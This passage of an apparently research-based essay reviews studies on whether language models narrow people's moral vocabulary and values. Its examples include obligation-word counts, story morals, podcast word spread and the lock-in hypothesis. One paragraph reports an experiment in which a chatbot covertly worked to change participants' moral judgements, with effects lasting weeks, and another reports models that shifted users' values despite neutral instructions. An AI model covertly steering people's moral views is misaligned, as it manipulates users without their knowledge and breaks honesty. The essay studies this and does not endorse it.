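| Fiction | 25.7 | 7.6 (GPT-4o), 9.7 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| School essays | 52.9 | 25.3 (GPT-4o) |
| Personal advice and moral verdicts | 47.9 and 51.0 | 13.0 to 33.5 (eleven models) |

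Among the first four kinds of writing, the gap is largest in the school essays. American teenagers wrote these in timed tests, mostly to persuade readers about computers or library censorship, so adults might have used fewer "shoulds". The comparison of eleven models is better evidence that the gap is general. The models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Mistral, responded to requests for personal advice and to posts on a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. All eleven used fewer obligation words than people did, so one company's decisions cannot explain the gap.

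In news-style narrative and answers to questions, models used some words for obligation more often than people did. They averaged 3.4 uses of "must" per 10,000 words, compared with 2.5 for people, and 5.3 uses of "need to", compared with 4.4. But they used "have to" only 1.7 times, compared with 5.3 for people. In fiction, however, GPT-4o and Claude used "must" and "need to" less than people did, and in the school essays GPT-4o hardly used "need to" at all.

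Hart and colleagues attribute this to the formal prose in the training data. Library notices use "must" where people talking to each other say "have to". In one pair of stories about a mother who fears that her daughter is turning into a Disney princess, a character in the human version cries, "I have to, for my own safety!", while someone in GPT-4o's version says, "we really need to talk about these proposals". But the explanation only partly fits the evidence. If models just followed published prose, they should use an expression more freely when it has become more common in books. "Need to" fits this prediction, but models underuse "have to" and "should" whether or not those expressions have become more common. Hart and colleagues accept that tuning probably matters as well.

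Their method also cannot distinguish obligations from guesses. They list "must be a witch" among the expressions of obligation in the human story, although the speaker is probably concluding that somebody is a witch.

Even a real shortage of these words would not show that models lack moral concepts. "Should" and "ought" are thin words, and Anscombe advised people to stop saying "morally wrong" and call acts unjust or untruthful instead. If a model wrote "that would be disloyal" where a person wrote "you shouldn't", it would use fewer obligation words but say more about what was wrong. Hart and colleagues did not count thick words such as "disloyal", so their figures cannot show whether models use them in place of thin ones or just make fewer demands.

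### The morals of fourteen stories

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, studied moral language more directly, by asking people and models for the moral of a story. They machine-translated summaries of 14 novels from different countries into 14 languages. Three people wrote a moral for each version, for a total of 588. Seven models did the same, with instructions to answer as a native speaker from the country concerned. The two large models were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the smaller ones were Gemma 3, Phi-3, Qwen3 and two versions of Aya.

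Software then scored how close the morals were in meaning. Morals written by GPT-4o and Gemini were closer to individual readers' morals than those of two readers in the same language were to each other. But the two models' morals varied much less between languages than people's did. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals and in seven of Gemini's. Two of the smaller models' morals varied more than people's, but Wu and Piper think this was because those models wrote poor morals.

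The human data show very little cultural difference that the large models could have erased. Morals that people wrote for the same story in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. Those written in the same language were only 0.011 more similar, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). With three readers for each version, the study could easily have missed subtle effects. Still, these readers differed mainly as individuals, and the models mostly failed to reproduce those individual differences.

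The comparison is also slightly unfair to the models, because 42 people wrote the human morals for each story, while each model wrote 14 by itself. A person who had to write 14 morals for the same story would probably repeat herself too.

Readers nevertheless consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people, including people from their own country, in a survey of more than 2,100 pairwise choices covering five of the stories. When both morals came from people, readers slightly favoured the one from their own culture. Their preference for GPT-4o's morals is therefore poor evidence that those morals represented their culture well.

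Wu and Piper also had GPT-4o and Gemini label the morals with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, benevolence and power. GPT-4o labelled 35.9% of the human morals as expressing none of the ten, compared with 2.6% of the models' morals. Gemini applied the labels much more freely, and its figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. In both sets of labels, the models overused values that were already common among people, such as security and benevolence, and underused rarer ones, such as power, achievement and hedonism. This could hide real differences between cultures, because in earlier surveys that Wu and Piper cite, most cultures ranked the ten values similarly but differed in how strongly they endorsed the less popular ones.

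The human morals that fit none of the ten values may be especially informative. After reading about a Korean novel, a German-speaking reader wrote "Fate takes strange paths" and a Dutch-speaking reader wrote "Fate always finds you." One of GPT-4o's morals for the same novel was "Self-sacrifice can bring great love." The remarks about fate don't recommend any action, so they are hard to match with values such as security or achievement. A list of values that people share everywhere will also tend to miss a value that only one community holds.

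### Principles in place of roles

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg divided moral reasoning into six stages. People at stages 1 and 2 think about punishment and their own interests. People at stages 3 and 4 appeal to other people's expectations and to rules, and those at stages 5 and 6 appeal to abstract principles such as universal rights.

Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a case about breaking a promise. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Of more than 600 answers, 86% were at Kohlberg's stages 5 and 6, compared with roughly 20% of people's reasoning. Only 10% of the models' answers were at stage 4, where about half of people's reasoning falls.

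This difference matters for lost values because people often justified them by someone's role. A Victorian widow wore mauve because a wife owed it to her husband, and a man in northern Albania may avenge his brother because his family expects it. Kohlberg would have placed most such reasons at stage 3 or 4. A model that nearly always appeals to universal principles will seldom mention such obligations.

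However, the 86% figure needs some caution because other AI models assigned the stages. Kasat and colleagues also admit that their argument may be circular, because developers tune models to use the same kind of language that Kohlberg ranked highest. And an answer's stage reveals little about its content, since two answers at stage 5 can rest on different values.

Kasat and colleagues go further and suggest that models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without reasoning that way. Some models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, did give high-minded justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage of moral reasoning. But people show this mismatch too, and it does not reveal which moral concepts a model can use. Asking the models to speak as different kinds of people, such as a Victorian aunt, would have been more helpful. Kasat and colleagues tried only the role of a moral philosopher,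 who could hardly avoid talking about principles.

### Where judgements converge and where they scatter

In *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested whether GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, gives different moral judgements in different languages. They used 13 questions from two large international surveys, which ask people to rate how justifiable an act is on a scale from 1 to 10. They asked the model each question ten times in every language used in the surveys, and compared its answers with those of people in each country.

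The results depended on the subject. In every language, the model almost completely condemned tax cheating, fare dodging, bribery and false benefit claims, and was harsher than people generally were. Its answers about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex clustered around those typical of rich Western countries, so the differences between countries shrank. Vicario and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this made the model stricter or more lenient than people elsewhere. Its answers about the death penalty, suicide and prostitution showed no such clear pattern.

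The model's answers about political violence varied more than people's. People in nearly all the countries rejected it, while the model often answered near the middle of the scale, depending on the language. But this finding rests on a single question, and Vicario and colleagues suspect that the answers depended on how severe a kind of violence the phrase suggested. If so, differences caused by wording could be mistaken for moral diversity.

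Models also make mistakes when describing people's values. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people elsewhere.

The values that a model mentions may differ from those it favours in a choice. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether a woman should move to a city or stay in a small town. The models had to pick one of two options without explaining why. All three favoured benevolence and connection less often than any other group of values, and regularly preferred exploration and growth. Yet GPT-4o and Gemini had overused benevolence in Wu and Piper's study of story morals. This may be because a model can praise kindness in a moral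 without rejecting another value, whereas each dilemma required it to choose one value over another. Chen and colleagues did not compare the models' choices with people's, so their result does not show whether people would have chosen differently.

Models also differ from one another. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from xAI used the language of care and fairness less than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared the values in alternatives that people and six models devised for moral dilemmas. Cooperation accounted for 7.3% of people's alternatives, 6.0% of GPT-5's and 21.3% of Llama 3.3 70B's. Someone who consulted several models would therefore find more variety than someone who used only one. But all six models differed from people in some of the same ways.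 Respect accounted for 1.3% of people's alternatives and between 5.3% and 11.3% of the models', while adaptability accounted for 6.0% of people's and no more than 3.3% of any model's.

### What rewriting removes

Many people write a text and then ask a model to improve it. Sourati and colleagues imitated this by having GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite texts that people had written before ChatGPT appeared. The rewritten texts kept nearly the same meaning, according to software that compared them. But their complexity usually varied less, and the significant reductions in variation ranged from 21% to 50%.

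Some of the writers had also completed questionnaires about their moral values. In the original texts, people who cared more about purity tended to use more words related to sanctity. After the models rewrote the texts, Sourati and colleagues could no longer detect this link. If a model changes "hallowed ground" to "an important site", for example, a reader will still know which place the writer means, but not why visitors might treat it with reverence.

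Rewriting did not remove every sign of the same value, though. People who cared about purity also used more religious words, and this link was as strong after rewriting as before. Some of the other changes were small, such as the fall from 0.075 to 0.060 in the correlation between valuing loyalty and using words about friends, which Sourati and colleagues counted as lost. Programs that guessed people's moral values from their writing became less accurate after rewriting but still did better than chance. They also became more likely to predict strong moral concerns, so rewriting seems to have made people sound more moral while making their particular values harder to identify.

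### Missing concepts or a default style

A model may leave out a moral idea because it lacks the concept, or because it does not use the concept unless prompted. Wu and Shi (2026) provide the best evidence about this in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. They also tested some of the newest models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

In their main scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment he never gave. People and models rated the doctor's possible motives for reporting the colleague on a six-point scale. All four Claude models rated the doctor higher than people did on concern for others (by 0.59 to 1.59 points) and lower on eagerness to harm his colleague (by 0.08 to 1.71 points). So at least one difference between models' moral language and people's was still present in late 2026. It is less certain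 that the shortage of obligation words persists, because Hart and colleagues tested older models.

Wu and Shi then studied Google's Gemma 4 more closely, because they could examine its internal states. They used a similar story, in which an insurance employee finds that his colleagues have misled customers. When people explained in their own words why he acted as he did, 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass his colleagues, compared with no more than 1% of Gemma's. But when they added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, 55% to 93% of Gemma's answers mentioned such a wish. Adding an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair had almost no effect.

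Gemma could apply the concept of spite, but it seldom did so without a reason in the story. In the scenario about the doctor, Wu and Shi measured how strongly its internal states represented a wish to harm and found the signal about as low as its ratings, so the model was not forming a suspicion that its developers had trained it not to express.

Gemma's explanations also mentioned duty less often than people's did. When the employee reported the problem to his own company or to the regulator, duty appeared in 72% to 74% of people's explanations and 35% of Gemma's, which more often mentioned concern for others. This is somewhat similar to the shortage of "should" and "have to", but it involves the reason for an act as well as the choice of words. Gemma probably doesn't lack the concept of duty either, because it rated duty very highly when a question named it.

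Other research suggests that models can use several moral vocabularies. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier studies in which researchers identified broad kinds of moral concern from a model's internal states. It also describes a study in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

For familiar concepts, the evidence mostly suggests that models have a default style, but asking for another style does not always produce one. Wu and Piper told their models to answer as native speakers of 14 languages, and GPT-4o and Gemini still gave much the same morals in each. When the instructions were also in the local language, Gemini's morals varied more but GPT-4o's varied less.

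Spite is also an easy case, since novels and newspapers are full of it. None of these studies asked a model to use a rare moral vocabulary, such as the Kanun's or the respectful level of Javanese. A model could probably explain half-mourning well, because Victorian magazines printed so much advice about it. It might even write a convincing reply to an anxious widow. But no instruction can draw out a concept that is missing from the text the model learned from. Many values fall between these extremes, because the records contain the words for them but few examples of how people used those words.

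Following McDowell's argument, researchers could test models on such values by asking them to apply an old word to a new case. The case of Carson Walks Over Ice's elephants would no longer be a good test, because a model may have read what the elders decided. Researchers could instead ask elderly Javanese speakers which verb a girl should use when she calls an uncle younger than herself to dinner, and then ask a model the same question. A model that had learned only from word lists would probably choose the right verb for a father or a schoolfriend but the wrong one for the uncle.

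## Whether widespread AI use could make values unrecoverable

For widespread AI use to make a value unrecoverable, several things would have to happen in turn. A chatbot that seldom mentions duty does not by itself weaken anyone's sense of duty, since people could read its advice, find it bland and go on talking as they always have.

1. Models use a narrower range of moral language than people do.
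2. People who use the models pick up that narrower language.
3. The change lasts.
4. Communities stop teaching the older concepts to their children.
5. The records, teachers and customs that would let someone bring the concepts back disappear.

Comparisons of models' writing with people's, such as Hart and colleagues' count of obligation words, support the first step, at least for how models write by default. The other four steps need separate evidence. As an illustration with invented numbers, if each of the four had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier steps had happened, the chance of all four happening would be about 24%.

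### Whether people pick up a model's language

Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to draft an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept by pressing a key. The model often suggested pizza or sushi as the favourite food and Christmas as the festival.

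The AI suggestions saved time and supplied about half the text in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans'. The two groups' essays became more alike, mainly because the Indians' writing moved towards the Americans' style, though these effects were small. A program could identify a writer's country from an essay 91% of the time when the writer worked without AI, and 84% of the time when the writer used it. For the emails, which gave people little reason to mention dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%.

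However, much of this similarity came from text the model wrote. Someone who accepts "finds you well" at the start of an email saves some typing but may never say it aloud. In a short survey after the writing task, the Indian and American participants still differed on eight of the ten values measured. Both groups included people who had written without AI, so the survey can't rule out an effect, but it provides no evidence that their values converged along with their prose.

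Speech is a better test than writing, because nobody can complete a spoken sentence by accepting an AI's suggestion. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched unscripted podcasts for words that ChatGPT overuses. Their study, since extended to April 2026, covers more than 800,000 episodes. They compared each word with a blend of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than this comparison predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, and the increase was clear for 13 of them.

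They also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 players noticed the pattern.

Still, people who favor one word can understand its alternatives, just as someone who says "mug" knows what a cup is. A decline in the words ChatGPT avoids would be more relevant evidence of lost concepts, but Yakura and colleagues found no corresponding decline in podcasts.

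Hardly any of the words that have spread are moral ones, but "boast" is an exception. People who say that someone boasts are usually criticising him for talking too proudly about himself, but chatbots often write that a hotel boasts a pool. If podcasters picked up that use, the word has become more common without people using it more often to criticise anyone.

Words that language models overuse have also spread in written news, and not only in English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had a version of GPT-4.1 finish journalists' sentences and identified the 20 words it overused most in each language. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, those words became more common in the news in 26 of the 34 languages. Their frequency rose by an average of 15% across all 34, while comparison words became slightly rarer. Many of the overused words had similar meanings across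 languages. In 24 of the languages, for example, the 200 most overused words included a verb for emphasising something.

These changes affect a small part of anyone's vocabulary. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that they involved slightly over a thousand words in scientific papers and left the vocabulary as a whole largely unchanged. The changes also varied across the 170 question-and-answer websites that Liu (2026) studied in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*. Words that models overuse became about 29% more common on the third of sites where people edited answers least, and did not change on the third where they edited most. People who revise their own writing may remove such words, or they may use chatbots less.

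Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review research on language, perspectives and reasoning, and warn that models reinforce dominant styles and marginalize others. They point out that people who never use a chatbot may be affected too, because people tend to match the tone of the people they talk to. But much of their evidence about changes in people concerns style, for example in college application essays and Reddit posts. Good evidence shows that people pick up models' ordinary words and phrases, but the evidence that they pick up a narrower moral vocabulary is only indirect.

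### How long the influence lasts

The rise of "delve" did not last. By early 2026, podcasters in science and technology were using it about 15% less than would have been expected without ChatGPT. People had come to recognise it as a mark of machine writing, and newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected. People could avoid "delve" because they had noticed it, but they are much less likely to notice a word that chatbots leave out.

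The most direct evidence about values comes from *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), in which 200 American adults wrote advice about three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in another city or stay where his partner is happy. After each dilemma, they rated how much various values mattered to them. Before advising on the second, 150 discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed text written by AI. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value.

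On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, the people who had talked with a model shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal goals and away from social ones, compared with those who only read, mainly because they gave more weight to values such as achievement and power. The difference had almost vanished by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a model. The people who had talked with a model did not come to rank the same values highest. They varied less than the readers in how sharply they ranked some values above others, but this was partly because the readers had become more varied.

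The whole session usually took about half an hour, so it can't show what happens to someone who consults a chatbot every day for years. Even a temporary shift could matter, because all three models shifted values in much the same direction just when people were making up their minds. A woman who takes a job in another city after such a conversation has still relocated, even if her values are back to normal by the evening.

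The effects of deliberate persuasion seem to last longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then tried to change some of these judgements without telling them. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1 on a nine-point scale, and was 7.0 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. The participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that had discussed other things with them.

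This was a small study, and only 47 people returned for the follow-up. The chatbot argued against high ratings and for raising low ones, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report further checks that rule out this drift as the cause of the changes. Even so, the participants had changed their verdicts on particular acts without losing any concept they needed to judge them.

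Two experiments on creativity suggest that AI can make people's ideas more alike without persuading them, and that this can last after they stop using it. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) studied 61 students over seven days, with a follow-up 30 days later. Those who used ChatGPT produced increasingly similar ideas, and the similarity persisted after they stopped, though the improvement in their creativity did not. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) likewise found that people who had received strategies from a model produced less varied ideas afterwards. Generating ideas is not quite the same as making moral decisions, but these results make it harder to assume that every influence fades by itself. The evidence on duration is mixed, and none of it covers people's moral views for more than a few weeks.

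### The lock-in model

AI's influence might last if people and models kept reinforcing each other. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani describe how this could happen through a loop in which models reproduce the most common ways of writing, people absorb them, and developers train new models on what those people write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model a similar idea mathematically in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their model, a whole population can become certain of something false.

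Suppose 100 people and one AI system are estimating the same quantity. Each person keeps collecting evidence, which is noisy but correct on average, and reports her belief to the system. The system combines everyone's beliefs and publishes the result, and she moves her own belief towards it. She mistakenly treats the result as new evidence, although it is based partly on what she reported earlier. She therefore counts her own evidence twice, and the system counts it again when she next reports her belief.

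What happens next depends on how much the participants trust one another. Let N be the number of participants, including the system. Let λ₁ be the weight the system gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the system's. When the system announces something with a certain amount of confidence, each of the N − 1 people takes on a fraction λ₂ of that confidence, and the system later takes back a fraction λ₁ from each of them. The original confidence therefore returns multiplied by

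(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this number is 1 or less, new evidence eventually outweighs old opinions and everyone approaches the truth. If it is more than 1, old opinions build up faster than new evidence arrives, and people become ever more confident of a false answer. With 100 people and weights of 0.1, the number is exactly 1. With weights of 0.2 it is 4, so each round trip quadruples the old confidence. But a large population does not guarantee lock-in, because people tend to give less weight to others' opinions as the group grows.

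Of the three kinds of loss, the model best describes a value losing its authority when everyone settles on a rival. Everybody in the model ends up believing nearly the same number, but any of them could still understand a different one. The model therefore does not show how people could lose the ability to understand a value.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 artificial people, using a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano. The artificial people started with opinions on four subjects from a Reddit debating forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted an authority that had access to everyone's opinions. On every subject, opinions varied at first but ended up bunched towards one end of the range. However, the same model simulated both the public and the authority, and the artificial people had no way to check an opinion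 against the world.

Their evidence about real people comes from WildChat, a set of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what users typed. This variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. They then examined three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, because newer versions had learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, variety turned downwards each time. When they followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for other differences between them, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after the switches, but only two did so clearly.

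People could type a narrower range of ideas into a chatbot without holding a narrower range of values. For example, someone who discovers that it is good at wedding speeches may stop asking it about God. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. They suggest that companies could test the hypothesis properly by randomly varying what their chatbots do.

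### The steps that rest on argument

Evidence about podcasts and questionnaires does not show that communities will stop teaching older concepts or that the means of recovering those concepts will disappear, and both predictions are supported only by argument.

To illustrate the argument about teaching, suppose a Javanese-speaking teenager wants to thank his uncle for a gift but is afraid of getting the respectful words wrong. He asks a chatbot for a polite message, and it gets every word right. The uncle is pleased, and nobody corrects the boy because the message has no mistakes. But the boy hasn't learned the words, so his younger sister won't learn them from him. As far as the family can tell, nobody has rejected or neglected the old form of respect.

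Widespread AI use could make values unrecoverable, but it would at most be one pressure among several. The children of Jetak were already losing krama for other reasons. A boy also can't easily consult a chatbot before answering his uncle at dinner, so families that still expect krama in conversation would still have a reason to teach it.

The means of recovering a value seem less likely to disappear where people have left plenty of records. Using chatbots doesn't destroy those records, but it could make them easier to misread. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that models changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. If a student asks a model to modernise a Victorian letter, it might change "she is in mourning" to "she is grieving", which loses the reference to the rules of mourning and how long they applied.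 Anyone who doubted the new version could still check the original letter, but a smooth paraphrase gives readers little reason to do so.

Values that only old people remember are already becoming harder to recover as those people die. AI could make these values unrecoverable just by keeping younger people satisfied with what they have until no one is left to teach them.

### Schools, print and broadcasting

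Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani acknowledge that global communication was reducing linguistic variety long before chatbots. Schools, such as those that taught Hualapai and Canadian Indigenous children, probably did the most damage to small communities, because they had power over their pupils. Nobody yet has to use a chatbot the way those children had to use English.

Print had more mixed effects. Publishers favoured a standard form of each language, but they also printed the Wampanoag Bible and the magazines that explained half-mourning, which later helped people recover or understand what had been lost. Chatbots leave less of a record because most of their answers stay in private conversations.

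Yakura and colleagues compare chatbots with early broadcasting because in both cases many people listen to a few sources. They illustrate the danger with a simple simulation of people who copy their neighbours' words. A single source that never changed its preferred word had much more influence when it was connected to many people than when it was an ordinary member of the network. It even influenced people who had no direct contact with it.

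Unlike a radio announcer, a chatbot can write people's letters for them. Its influence is also harder to spot because it gives each person a new answer instead of repeating one broadcast to everybody. But people can also ask it questions, such as why widows wore mauve, which a radio listener in 1930 could not do.

The history of schooling suggests that a standard way of speaking spreads fastest when people with power reward it. Chatbots may therefore have more influence on how people write once schools use them to mark essays or employers use them to sort applications. An applicant who gave up a job because his father expected him at home might then write only that he "values work-life balance". He would know what he had left out, but a younger brother who learned to write applications from his example might not.

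### Models trained only on old texts

AI could also help to keep old values understandable. A historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement can't set aside the knowledge that the Second World War followed, and Broadstreet's *History LLMs* points out that a model trained on modern text has the same problem. Some researchers have therefore trained models only on old documents. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. They taught it to converse using material such as etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, where a reader of the time might well have looked up how to mourn.

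In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk with either talkie or a current model, GPT-5.5, and guess how that model would judge morally disputed situations. People tend to think that earlier generations were more moral than their own. Participants who talked with talkie came to believe this less strongly than those who talked with GPT-5.5. The experimenters warn that such conversations, though they can evidently change what people think of the past, don't establish what people in 1930 actually believed.

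There are good reasons for that warning. Some later documents were accidentally included in talkie's training data, and it can give some information about the Second World War. Levine and colleagues also used Claude models to rate its answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they admit that this made its behaviour less true to its period. After such training, an earlier version wrote in lists, like a modern website. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to avoid some of this by training a model to answer questions with responses taken directly from historical documents.

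Half-mourning would be a good test of whether these models have recovered any understanding. Researchers could remove one year of *Sylvia's Home Journal* from the training data, ask the model the questions about mourning that readers sent in that year, and compare its answers with those the magazine printed. This would be McDowell's test of applying a word to new cases, with Victorians' own answers as the standard.

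Most lost values will not have left enough text to train a model on. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports a model trained on pre-modern works in Classical Chinese. No collection nearly as large exists for Crow or Wampanoag. Old documents also over-represent people who could write and get into print. A model trained on them might represent the values of a Victorian magazine editor much better than those of a housekeeper like Sophia Lewis.

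Where detailed records survive, a model that can explain a moral vocabulary no longer in use could prevent some loss of understanding. It might also help people notice that they need an old value, which an archive cannot do by itself. When the widow's colleagues ask a chatbot whether to invite her to a party, it could mention that the Victorians had a custom for this situation. There is no evidence that today's chatbots would mention it unprompted, but developers could train them to.

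The same model could do little to restore the practice, because strangers in Leeds would still not know what the widow's colours meant. It could do even less to restore the authority of half-mourning. With enough skill, it might persuade her that she owed it to her husband to wear mauve for another six months. But a custom has authority when people think less of those who ignore it, and few widows would care about a chatbot's criticism.

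### Tools for languages with few speakers

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has built AI tools for its own community. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading phrases, and about 2,500 people contributed some 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build a program that transcribes spoken Māori, partly to make its decades of recordings of older speakers more accessible. It has kept control of the data instead of selling it to a technology company.

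AI may be able to do the most for understanding by transcribing the backlog of recordings in endangered languages. A learner could then search the archive for every time an elder said that someone's *mana* had suffered, listen to those recordings, and work out what the cases had in common. If the program transcribed a word incorrectly, Māori speakers could correct it.

A chatbot that spoke such a language well could also help people practise. Javanese teenagers who are afraid of misusing krama could try it out on the chatbot without offending anyone. A Canadian who understands her mother tongue but no longer speaks it could rehearse with the chatbot before trying to talk to her aunt. This would only prepare them, since the respect is meant for the uncle or aunt. And if children found the chatbot easier to talk to than their grandparents, it could reduce the contact that language nests were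 set up to create.

Poor machine text could undo much of this good. In 2025, Wikipedia decided to close its Greenlandic edition. People who did not speak Greenlandic had written most of the articles, many of them with machine translation, and some of the results were nonsense. Developers often train language models on Wikipedia, so a model can learn Greenlandic from an earlier program's mistakes.

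A bad page does little harm in English because good ones far outnumber it. But if speakers of a small language have written 1,000 web pages and somebody adds 9,000 machine translations, nine out of ten pages are unreliable, and a learner can't easily tell which. A program might, for example, always use the Javanese word *mangan* for eating, even when a son is talking about his father and should use a more respectful word. The sentence would still look correct to a beginner, and a later model trained on the page may learn that sons talk about their fathers this way.

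Bad text of this kind mainly threatens understanding and does the most harm after the last fluent speakers have died. Baird's colleagues could correct a Wampanoag verb because they had old documents they knew were genuine. Their successors will need to tell those documents apart from machine-made imitations. Communities could protect themselves with few resources by keeping dated copies of what fluent speakers wrote and said, and by labelling anything a machine produced.

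### What would show that a loss was under way

Researchers could test whether AI use is causing people to lose a value by measuring what they can do without help. They could find a community where older people still use a concept confidently, and compare young people who rely heavily on AI with others of the same age and background who don't. Both groups would apply the old words to new situations, and the older people would judge their answers. Another rise in words like "delve" would not be evidence that anyone was losing a value, and neither would a fall in words for duty in newspapers if chatbots had written more of the articles.

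Because heavy users may differ from light users in other ways, an experiment would give stronger evidence than comparing the two. Researchers could give half of a group of Javanese teenagers a tool that wrote respectful messages for them, then test everyone a year later without it. If the teenagers who had used the tool were worse at choosing a verb for an uncle younger than their mother, the tool would have replaced some of their learning. If they were better, it would have helped them learn. If both groups had declined equally, something other than the tool would have caused the decline.

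A single bad result would not show that the concept was becoming unrecoverable, because the teenagers could still ask their grandparents. It would be more serious if their ability did not return after months without the tool, and if their younger siblings did even worse.

An earlier sign might be that older people stop correcting children's word choices. The mother in Jetak still objected to *mangan*. If mothers like her let it pass because a phone could supply the right word whenever it mattered, children would no longer learn that it was a mistake. The loss would then be under way, even if their messages to their uncles were still polite.
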